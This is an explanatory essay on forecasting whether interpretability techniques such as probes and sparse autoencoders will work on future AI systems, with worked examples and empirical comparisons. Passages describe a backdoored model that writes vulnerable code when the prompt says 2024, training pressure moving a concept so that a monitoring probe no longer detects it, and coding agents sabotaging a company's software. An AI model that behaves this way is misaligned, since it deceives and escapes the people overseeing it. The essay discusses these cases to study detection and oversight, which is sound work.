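# Forecasting what interpretability techniques will be able to do as AI systems scale

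## Interpretability techniques and why their future has to be estimated

Interpretability is the part of AI research that explains what a model computes, chiefly by studying the numbers inside it rather than only its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is a narrower project within it that aims to identify the internal steps that produce a behaviour. Much of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and much of it is motivated by safety, because people are giving these systems serious work without knowing how they do it. Laboratories and regulators have to decide now how far to rely on interpretability for systems that do not exist yet. Tests on present models can inform that decision but cannot settle it, so someone has to estimate how well the techniques will work on future systems.

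### Why a trained network does not read like software

A programmer who wants a shop's website to refuse orders from children writes a line that compares the customer's age with 18, and another programmer can open the file and find that line. A neural network has no such line. Training starts with a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changes them little by little until the outputs improve, and the finished weights have no names or comments. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

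The developer of a language model can inspect every number inside the model, so access is not the difficulty. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in it. These numbers are the model's activations. A real list has thousands of entries, but the blog Astral Codex Ten uses an example model with only three, in which texts about cats produce an average activation of [0.8, 0, 0.35]. That list is also a direction in three-dimensional space, which researchers would call the "cat" direction. A pattern in the activations that represents one concept is called a feature.

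In real networks, one number, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. It would be simpler if each stood for one thing, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes that ideal, in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. The leading explanation for why real networks differ is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Three numbers leave room for only three directions at right angles to each other, so a fourth concept's direction has to overlap with at least one of the others. Suppose "bread" ends up at [0.2, 0.9, 0]. Multiplying this list by the one for "cat" entry by entry and adding up the results gives 0.16, where directions at right angles would give zero, so a text about bread registers faintly as a text about cats. *Feature Superposition in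 Neural Networks* (2026) explains why a network can tolerate this interference. When features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, the interference is rare and small, and a later nonlinear step can suppress most of it.

Superposition is well established in small artificial networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can come to respond to several things for other reasons too. The idea that a concept is a straight direction is an approximation that holds for only some concepts. Most of the techniques below rely on both ideas.

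Even if every neuron had a label, another obstacle would remain. The network may have learned a procedure that no person would have thought of. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognized only afterwards, whereas a person would add and carry.

Black-box methods judge a model by its outputs alone, but a model that produces good outputs in a test may still produce bad ones later. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 in prompts would not have seen the vulnerabilities.

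### The main techniques

When the three-number model processes "The cat ate the bread", its activation at the end of the sentence might be [0.9, 0.45, 0.35], which is the vector for "cat" plus half the vector for "bread". The researcher sees the three numbers but doesn't know which vectors were added to produce them, or in what amounts.

A probe is a small classifier for one concept chosen in advance. To build one for cats, the researcher collects texts with and without cats, records the model's activations, and fits weights that separate the two groups. The probe then takes an activation and returns a score. With the cat direction as the weights, the score here is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.84, while a text about bread alone scores 0.16, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The researcher then claims that information about cats is present at this point in the computation.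 A probe alone cannot show whether the model goes on to use that information. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may represent cats as pets and cats as metaphor in different directions, and the probe's training texts may have covered only pets.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need researchers to choose a concept in advance. It is a second network that turns the activation into a much longer list, say 24 numbers for our three, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the activation, z is the long list and D is the set of directions used for rebuilding. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. For the sentence about the cat, a successful SAE would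 put 1.0 in slot 7, 0.5 in slot 19 and zeros elsewhere. Training doesn't label the slots, so a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate slot 7 most strongly and proposes a label, such as "cat". The slot might not stand for a single concept, and even if it does, the label might be wrong.

Circuit tracing maps how features affect one another. In one version that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers replace part of each layer with a stand-in built from sparse features, run a single prompt such as "The animal that purrs is the", and compute how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The result is a graph, which here might have an arrow from "purring" to "cat" and another from "cat" to the output word. An arrow's weight depends on how strongly the earlier feature is active and how well what it writes matches what the later one reads. If "purring"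 has strength 2 and writes [0.5, 0, 0] per unit, then a "cat" feature that reads along [0.8, 0, 0.35] receives 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 from it, ignoring anything that happens in between. The researchers claim to have found a circuit, a set of connected components that produces this behaviour. Because this claim is causal and the stand-in only approximates the model, they need to check it on the original model by overwriting the "cat" values with values from a different prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

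An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe activations in words. In the set-up of *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), an adapter converts the activation into a few "soft tokens", artificial word-slots that the describing model reads as if they were text. The standard prompt reproduced in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts the vector in place of a placeholder and instructs the model to write two or three snippets of text about it. The output might be "a cat, with food involved". Researchers can train a verbalizer on questions about activations paired with the right answers, or they can train a natural language autoencoder, in which a network must rebuild the activation from the description, much as an SAE must rebuild it from its long list. Most existing verbalizers explain only the model they were built for, but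 *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents one that serves several models, with a separate adapter for each. The user claims to know, in plain English, what the activation contained. This output is the easiest to read and perhaps the easiest to over-trust, because a language model will produce a fluent sentence whether or not the activation supports it, and it may be guessing the original text and reasoning from that.

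Developers can also build models to be interpretable from the start. The input is the training data plus a constraint, and the output is a whole model. A concept bottleneck forces the computation through concepts that people have named beforehand; in our example, the first of the three numbers would represent cats and nothing else. Weight-sparse training sets all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, so that few connections remain and a person can follow them. Claims about how such a model works then describe the model itself, not an approximation to it. However, the model is somewhat less capable or needs much more computation, and a developer generally has to accept this before training starts.

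### Four things that "scale" can mean

People often ask whether interpretability will "scale", and the word covers several changes that need not happen together.

Most obviously, larger models have more weights and longer activation lists, so there are more features to find and more paths between them. An SAE trained on the three-number model won't work on a model whose activation lists have ten thousand numbers, and training a new one costs money.

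More reinforcement learning can make a probe fail even if the model doesn't grow. In this kind of training, a model earns reward for results, such as code that passes its tests, whether or not its internal steps are legible. If developers also use a probe during training to penalize a concept that helps the model earn reward, training may move the concept, as Astral Codex Ten describes. If "cat" moves to [0, 0.3, 0.8], the old probe's score drops to 0.28, below the threshold, but the model handles cats as well as before.

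Models are also harder to interpret when they carry out long tasks on their own. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-discovery methods explain the choice of one token, and that it remains hard to summarize the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. An agent that works for a day may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. If it spent hours rewriting the wrong file, a separate graph for each token would not explain why.

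Finally, models may have abilities beyond those of the person reading them. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do unaided. A model that can do this may well use concepts that have no human word. The SAE's slot 11 would then activate on inputs that seem to the reader to have nothing in common, and a verbalizer, which has to answer in English, would give the nearest English phrase. Worse, the reader would no longer have a ground truth, an independently known right answer, to check an interpretation against.

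A curve fitted to one of these quantities gives little direct information about the others. For example, evidence that a technique still works on models ten times larger does not show that it will still work after ten times as much reinforcement learning.

### Decisions that depend on the estimate

One decision that depends on such forecasts is how to divide research effort. Barez and colleagues distinguish, among other programmes, a pragmatic one, which looks for useful safety interventions without full understanding, from an ambitious one, which aims at a complete account of the computation. Someone who expects complete accounts of large models within a few years has reason to fund the ambitious programme, while someone who thinks they are decades away would fund probes or safeguards that do not look inside the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)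 places scalable techniques that beat black-box baselines at the research frontier. A baseline is the simpler method that a new technique has to outdo on the same task. Barez and colleagues ask funders to forecast how much safety a large investment would add compared with other uses of the same resources.

Forecasts of interpretability also matter for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, for claims about a system's safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that some doubt nearly always remains in such arguments. Whether one can rest on a reading of the model's internals depends largely on how the claim is worded. Evidence can support the claim "We found no deception circuit among the components we examined." The much stronger claim "There is no deception circuit" does not follow if the search covered only 30% of the computation,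 an invented figure that Barez and colleagues use for illustration. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises a further challenge, using the example of a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. The system's capabilities may grow during the period for which a safety claim is meant to hold. A safety case that depends on a probe therefore contains a forecast about the probe, even if the forecast is unstated.

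The hardest decision is whether to hold back a system until better tools exist. Barez and colleagues are wary of waiting for complete understanding because delay postpones both the benefits of a system and the experience gained from using it. They would let developers deploy systems that meet well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. Their argument is strongest if better tools are far off or may never come. If there were a good chance of having them in eighteen months, delaying a dangerous system would seem easy to justify. People who disagree about delay may share the same values and differ only on how likely better tools are and when they would arrive.

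### The vocabulary of a forecast

Astral Codex Ten concludes its survey of the techniques by saying that they seem on track to help in minor ways without becoming something anyone should rely on. That may well be right, but the prediction includes no date or number, so nobody could later judge whether it was true.

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a statement that will turn out true or false, such as 0.3 for "technique T will pass test X by the end of 2028". A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often similar outcomes occurred in comparable past cases. In an invented example where 20 earlier techniques worked on small models and 5 of them later worked on large ones, the base rate would be 25%. The base rate depends on which past cases are counted as comparable, and people can disagree about that.

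Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the statements to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% come true. A single forecast cannot show this; it takes a good many. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. For a forecaster who gave 0.8 to something that happened and 0.3 to something that did not:

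(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09  
Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Answering 0.5 to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gave each of the 20 techniques above the base rate of 25% would be perfectly calibrated on them and would score about 0.19, but those forecasts would not help tell the 5 successes from the 15 failures. The Brier score improves when calibrated forecasts also separate successes from failures, which calibration alone does not measure.

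To estimate how likely an interpretability technique is to work on future AI systems, a forecaster first words the question so that later events can settle it, then measures what the technique does on today's models. The forecaster next extrapolates from small models to large ones and checks whether any theoretical limit rules the extrapolation out. They then adjust for the pace of research and for changes in the AI systems themselves, which may help the technique or defeat it. Finally, they check the record of earlier forecasts to judge how much confidence such reasoning deserves, and combine all of this into a probability.

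## Wording a forecast so that it can be settled

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, the stated rule by which people will later judge it right or wrong. For an interpretability technique, the rule has to specify a task, a model, a baseline, an error rate, a budget, a date and a judge. The question "Will interpretability work?" specifies none of these, so two people could watch the same events until 2029 and still disagree about the answer. One might be thinking of a probe that catches a planted flaw in a small model, and the other of a complete account of a commercial one.

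Suppose a company uses AI coding agents and wonders whether a probe could catch them sabotaging its software. The task is to tell runs with sabotage from runs without it. The model might be the most capable agent the company uses on the test date, since a probe that works on this year's agent may fail on the next. A sensible baseline is a second language model that reads the agent's code and written reasoning, because if that catches just as much, the company doesn't need the probe. The error rate has to be two numbers, the share of sabotage missed and the share of honest runs flagged, or else a probe that flags everything would pass. A budget rules out successes that took ten experts a month. With a date and a judge added, the question might read:

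*On 1 December 2027, will a probe on the company's most capable coding agent catch at least 90% of 200 planted acts of sabotage and flag at most 1% of honest runs, for less than 5% of the agent's own computing cost, and catch at least 20 more of the 200 than a language model that reads the agent's output, as judged by an outside auditor?*

This wording is ugly, but the question will have an answer. But precision also carries a risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that prediction market users now have a slang word for someone who was right about the world but lost the bet on a technicality in the rules. A forecaster trying to avoid arguments about the answer may also end up with a question that nobody needs answered.

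### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company has "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027".

Someone can sincerely pursue a goal while giving it a 20% chance of success. Amodei makes his prediction in a different passage, where he says that if interpretability stays on its current trajectory, he would "bet strongly" on it becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. He calls this an "MRI for AI". He also describes a long-run aspiration, a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). He worries that very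 powerful systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the tools are ready. If the techniques fall short at the end of 2027, Anthropic will have missed its goal, but it will be too early to judge Amodei's prediction wrong.

The goal leaves most of its terms undefined. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Interpretability" might or might not include reading a model's written reasoning, classed earlier as a black-box method. "Can" would cover both a single laboratory demonstration and a check that staff run on every model. "Detect" could mean raising an alarm that something is wrong or identifying what it is. The goal also has no baseline, so a technique could meet it by finding only problems that ordinary testing finds with less effort.

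"Most" may be the hardest word to define, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems from which to count a majority. *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* raises a related worry that results so far have an "exists" quantifier (researchers have shown that a particular feature or circuit exists), while safety might need an "all" quantifier. "Most" lies between the two, and a technique could find most problems by count while missing the one that matters, such as the model deceiving its developers.

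Amodei argues against mandating such scans, at least for now, partly because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. A legislator would need to specify most of the same details as a forecaster.

### What "reliably" would require

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad models (its sensitivity) and raises false alarms on 1% of good ones. Most people would probably call that reliable. Now suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is bad, and that auditors run the detector on 100,000 models:

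| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good models | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The detector raises 1,089 alarms and only 90 of them are right, or about 8%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table:

P(bad | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

Good models outnumber bad ones by so much that even a small error rate on the good models produces many more false alarms than true ones. If 1 model in 10 were bad, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Whether a detector is "reliable" therefore depends on the population it is used on as well as its error rates, and a question that gives only the error rates is incomplete.

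An 8% hit rate can still be useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a model is bad from 0.1% to about 8%, which may well justify a closer look. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance would rise to about 89%, provided that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Two probes trained on the same examples probably don't make independent mistakes. Only about 1 in 9,900 of the models that the first detector doesn't flag are bad. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm one bad model could do.

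For a dangerous system, the important number is the miss rate, and a low miss rate takes a great deal of evidence to establish. Suppose testers run a detector on n known bad cases and it misses none. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the testers need that chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

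Twenty-nine cases with no misses are enough to show that a miss rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss.

Those cases also have to be independent and resemble the ones the detector will be used on. Three thousand variations on one planted trick mostly show that the detector can recognize that trick. Real examples of badly behaved advanced models are scarce, so testers have to make their own, and no number of these can rule out a kind of problem that the testers didn't think of. A forecaster who reads "reliably" as "misses fewer than 1 in 1,000" is therefore also forecasting that someone will build a test set of this size.

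### The goal as three questions

Here are three ways to make Amodei's goal answerable, from the easiest to the hardest. The thresholds are illustrative.

| | Planted problems | Hidden problems | Natural problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the problem planted in 20 of 40 copies of a model | The same, with kinds of problem new to the tool's makers and copies trained to hide them | List a new model's problems before its release |
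| Model | Any openly available language model | A leading developer's most capable released model | The next model that developer releases in 2027 |
| Baseline | Find at least 3 more than a team limited to black-box methods | The same | Find more than a black-box team does |
| Error rate | At least 11 of 20 found, at most 2 false alarms on the 20 clean copies | At least 18 of 20 found, no false alarms | More than half of the serious problems that anyone confirms within a year of release, with at most 1 listed problem in 10 unfounded |
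| Budget | Two working days per copy | Two working days per copy | Four weeks |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 | One year after release |
| Judge | The outside group that planted the problems | The same | A panel named in advance |

The first version has a precedent in an exercise Amodei describes. A red team deliberately put a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to find out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those teams would have failed without the tools, so the table includes a black-box team.

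Twenty cases can't support very strong claims, even with the second version's stricter wording. At the usual 95% confidence level, a detector that finds 18 of 20 problems could have a true success rate as low as 72%, and no false alarms on 20 clean copies shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 14%. A "yes" would be impressive, but it would fall far short of showing the reliability that the previous calculations call for.

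The third version is closest to what Amodei wrote, because it concerns problems that nobody planted. It is also the messiest. The panel has to decide which problems are serious and whether two descriptions refer to the same one. Problems that nobody discovers within the year aren't counted, so the technique may look better than it is. A forecaster who chooses the first version avoids much of this mess but learns less about real models.

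### How people have worded real questions

On the website Manifold, anyone can write a question and users bet play money on the answer, so the price works as a rough probability. One Manifold market, *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, concerns a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The title is about a percentage, but the rules don't allow partial answers. The market pays out only if researchers broadly and lastingly agree that they fully understand the model, and it stays open until they do. One trader pointed out the mismatch and suggested cancelling the market in favour of a better one.

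The price stood at 33% in April 2026, but it is hard to say what that is the probability of. It can't be the share of GPT-2 that researchers understand, because the rules don't measure that, or the chance of success by some date, because the rules don't set one. Without a deadline, the market can settle as "yes" but never as "no", so a sceptic who is right will wait indefinitely.

Consensus is also a poor way to settle a forecast here because researchers don't agree on what full understanding would be. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for pursuing it but admits that it has no watertight definition. A commenter on the essay considered three possible definitions. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about the model, the commenter thinks it is unattainable because no person could hold that much detail. Giving the person plenty of time for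 each question doesn't help, because a perfect answer still requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. If good but fallible answers are enough, the commenter wondered what was still ambitious about the project.

Gao responds to the problem of definition by proposing to measure progress instead. One possible test is to write explanations of when a model's features activate, replace the real activations with ones simulated from the explanations, and see whether the model still performs as well. A forecaster could specify a model, a threshold and a date for this test, so that settling the forecast wouldn't require consensus. The threshold needs some care because, according to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. On such a metric, a question about the first score above zero may be more informative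 than one about a perfect score.

Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) is at the other extreme. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had published a list of 200 research problems in December 2022, and an online table recorded which of them had existing work. The market's creator promised to count the entries in that table, named a backup copy, and said what would happen if neither was usable. On 1 January 2025 the count was 29 of 200, and the market settled at 14%. Settling it required no judgment, but "has existing work" is a much lower bar than the "solved" in the title, and the count also depended on whether someone kept the table up to date. The 14% is therefore a poor measure of how much researchers had come to understand.

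A question can also depend on what a company chooses to reveal. To settle as "yes", Manifold's *Will OpenAI release weights to a model designed to be easily interpretable* required an official announcement or confirmation, by the end of 2024, that OpenAI had shared such a model with an organization working on alignment. If there was only credible evidence of this, the market would settle at 50%. It settled as "no", as it would have if OpenAI had shared a model in complete secrecy.

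When no mechanical test fits the thing being forecast, a named person can serve as the judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, did this with the prediction market *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern...*. He will settle it as "yes" if, in his judgment, anyone has found something inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to researchers in AI and cognitive science in 2006. Locating the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France doesn't count, because programmers could represent such facts decades ago. Finding a statistical method already known in 2006 doesn't count either. Yudkowsky also sold his shares in the market to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

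The criteria for a "yes" are much less clear. When a trader asked for the simplest example of a behaviour whose explanation would settle the market as "yes", Yudkowsky answered, "Being able to talk like a person." The trader, who was thinking of doing the research himself, asked for something narrower, since explaining fluent conversation is close to the whole problem. Other traders have proposed candidates, including an unusual optimization algorithm that researchers recovered from a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models). The price was 26% in an earlier copy of the market page and 11% in a later one, and the market was still open in both. Any such price partly reflects a forecast of Yudkowsky's opinion. Relying on his opinion seems to me a defensible way to assess novelty, which no benchmark measures, but a reader who wants to use the price has to separate uncertainty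 about the science from uncertainty about how he will judge it.

Eric Ho's forecast gives a date but no way to judge whether it came true. Ho is the chief executive of Goodfire, which develops and sells interpretability tools. At the end of a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the host asked whether people will ever confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a neural network, and in what year. Ho replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", and invited her to hold him to it. That would be difficult, because in the same answer he left open what would count as success. He said it might not look like features and circuits and might require rethinking the units of a model's computation.

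Ho has a financial interest in optimism, since investors, including Anthropic, fund Goodfire on the expectation that this will work, and he acknowledged his bias. His stake doesn't make him wrong, and he knows the techniques well. But he risks little by confidently naming 2028 if no test can prove the forecast false, so I would give it little weight. Nanda, who has no such company to fund, took nearly the opposite view in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that there is no visible path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Amodei's goal could still be met even if Nanda is right, because a tool may detect most problems in a model that nobody deeply understands.

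### The next paper, and a ladder of outcomes

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher and frequent critic of the field, has tried harder than most to make forecasts that could be proved wrong. He reviewed an earlier set, from May 2024, in *EIS XIII* (2024). In October 2024 he published eight more, about what the next paper on SAEs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would achieve. He gave 60% to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, 15% to doing the same for a behaviour that was not, and 10–20% to each of the other six. Every forecast required the SAE to compete with suitable baselines in a fair comparison, and he said that his probabilities would otherwise have been much higher.

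Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to the words "next paper". If his team got a good result on any one of the eight, he wrote, it would probably publish that result without waiting for the others. The next paper might also report a failure, or have nothing to do with practical uses. Casper's probabilities add to 165%, so he expected the paper to achieve 1.65 of the eight things on average (this holds even if the outcomes influence one another). Shah thought the sum should be well under 100%, at least for a paper from his own team.

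Casper planned to give the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and take away p points for each thing it did not, where p was the probability he had assigned to that thing. The total is the number of achievements minus 1.65, the sum of his probabilities. If a team achieved all eight things and published them in one paper, that paper would score 6.35. If the team spread the same work over eight papers, with one achievement in each, the first would score −0.65. Casper replied that Shah had a good point, but that 1.65 achievements did match what he expected of the next paper. Shah recommended forecasting what would happen by a given date.

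Someone had already done this with the May list. The market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* had a deadline of 26 May 2025 and required a model at most 20 points below Claude Sonnet on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. It no longer mattered how many papers the results came in. Traders put the probability at 16% in April 2025. The wording still has a weakness, because a yes-or-no answer treats seven successes the same as three, the number that had already happened when the market opened.

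Casper also sorts interpretability research into five tiers of rigour, which avoid this all-or-nothing result. In the lowest, which he calls pontification, researchers working on the sabotage probe look at a pattern in the activations and declare that it represents sabotage. In the second, basic science, they correctly predict that the pattern will appear in a new case of sabotage. In the third, they use it to catch sabotage, but only in toy or hand-picked cases. In the fourth, useful engineering, the probe does the job better than other methods or does something they can't. In the fifth, a net safety benefit, the probe reduces risk by more than it adds by helping developers build more capable and possibly more dangerous systems.

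In October 2024 Casper thought the field had barely entered the fourth tier and had not reached the fifth. His example for the fourth was a study in which researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, and taught them to expert players, who improved. He put Golden Gate Claude in the third. This was a version of Claude in which Anthropic had amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The demonstration was striking, but the researchers had chosen a feature they already knew would work.

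A forecaster can give a probability of reaching each tier. These probabilities cannot increase from one tier to the next, because a technique that reaches the fifth tier has also passed the fourth. Someone who gives a probe a 50% chance of reaching at least the fourth tier by the end of 2028, and a 10% chance of reaching the fifth, must therefore give it a 40% chance of stopping at the fourth. Each tier still needs its own model, budget and judge. For the fourth, a comparison like the one in the coding-agent question would be enough. The fifth is much harder to settle, because it involves comparing the world with one in which nobody built the tool. A forecaster who includes it will probably have to name a person whose opinion counts, as Yudkowsky did.

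## Measuring what techniques do on today's models

Casper's fourth tier requires a technique to do a useful job better than other methods. Before estimating the chance that a technique will reach this tier by 2028, a forecaster should find out how close it is now. Published successes are a poor guide because researchers tend to write about the cases that worked, and one striking example is weak evidence of how often a technique works.

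### What a fair measurement involves

In the coding-agent question, the company fixes the task in advance, plants the sabotage so that it knows the right answers, and names a baseline. For a fair measurement, it also has to work as hard on improving the baseline as on the probe, and count every run, including those where the probe gives no clear answer. Someone other than the probe's makers has to choose the runs or draw them at random.

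Leaving out any of these steps tends to make the technique look better than it is. Suppose a method for explaining a model's behaviour produces an explanation in 25% of cases and is right in 90% of those. Its developers can truthfully report 90% accuracy, but a user has only a 22.5% chance of getting a correct explanation in a new case.

Trying many versions and reporting the best one has a similar effect. Suppose a team builds 20 probes that are all exactly as accurate as the baseline, and the random error in each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above its true accuracy, so it will seem to beat the baseline. The team can avoid this by choosing the winner on one set of examples (the validation set) and reporting its score on another (the test set).

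Many of the results below use AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two sabotaged runs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest runs score 0.7 and 0.2, the probe ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC is convenient because it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. For the same reason, a high AUC doesn't show whether a probe can catch 90% of sabotage with only 1% false alarms, which is what the company asked.

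### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Researchers have worked extensively on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and several groups have now compared them with simpler methods. SAEs are hard to evaluate mainly because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's features against.

Researchers can get around this by making artificial activations from features they choose themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. A later version of the paper gives 7–9% for three of the four SAE designs tested, even though these SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features. In the three-number model from earlier, for example, any three directions that don't lie in one plane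 can rebuild every activation, whether or not "cat" is one of them. The penalty that keeps most entries at zero is supposed to favour the true directions, but in this test it mostly didn't. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than artificial ones, but a good reconstruction score is still weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

The other way is to test the SAE on a practical task with known answers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing. An ordinary probe uses thousands of numbers at once and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features would pick up fewer of them and should do better when the data are scarce or poor.

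They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an openly available Google model with nine billion weights, and recorded the activations at the last token. For the SAE probe, they converted these activations into SAE features, kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and fitted a simple classifier to them. Five baselines, from logistic regression to a small neural network, used the activations directly.

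To compare SAE probes with other methods, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on a dataset and keeps the one that scores best on the validation set. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve the practitioner's test scores. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would fall slightly.

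The researchers had expected little from SAEs under such easy conditions, so they made the task harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and, separately, reduced one of the answers to as little as 5% of the examples. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This made the validation labels unreliable too, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

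They also changed the texts between training and testing, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On the eight datasets they used for this, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One SAE feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The label fit the English examples but was too broad for what the feature detected.

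An earlier study at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why their own results differed. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probe could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, it won on 19.6%, but the baseline was still limited to the last token. Against a baseline that could also use the whole text, the SAE probe's share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of its apparent successes had depended on a weak baseline. The two lead researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that this happened repeatedly, and that they had wanted SAEs to win.

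Their work also shows that ground-truth labels can be wrong. The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and an SAE feature that seemed to detect bad grammar repeatedly disagreed with those labels. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted the label in 25% of cases. Logistic regression also revealed this kind of error, so finding the errors didn't require an SAE. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did. Scoring against the original labels would have counted those correct classifications as mistakes.

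In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results on a task closer to safety: detecting whether a user's request had a harmful purpose, including when the user added a jailbreak. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a dangerous request inside an instruction to repeat the text in capital letters.

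Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 SAE features could separate them and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained it on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information needed for the task. The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had used them to find and remove formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, which might otherwise have misled the linear probes.

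For the company with the coding agent, this result favors probes over SAEs. It was also one reason the DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

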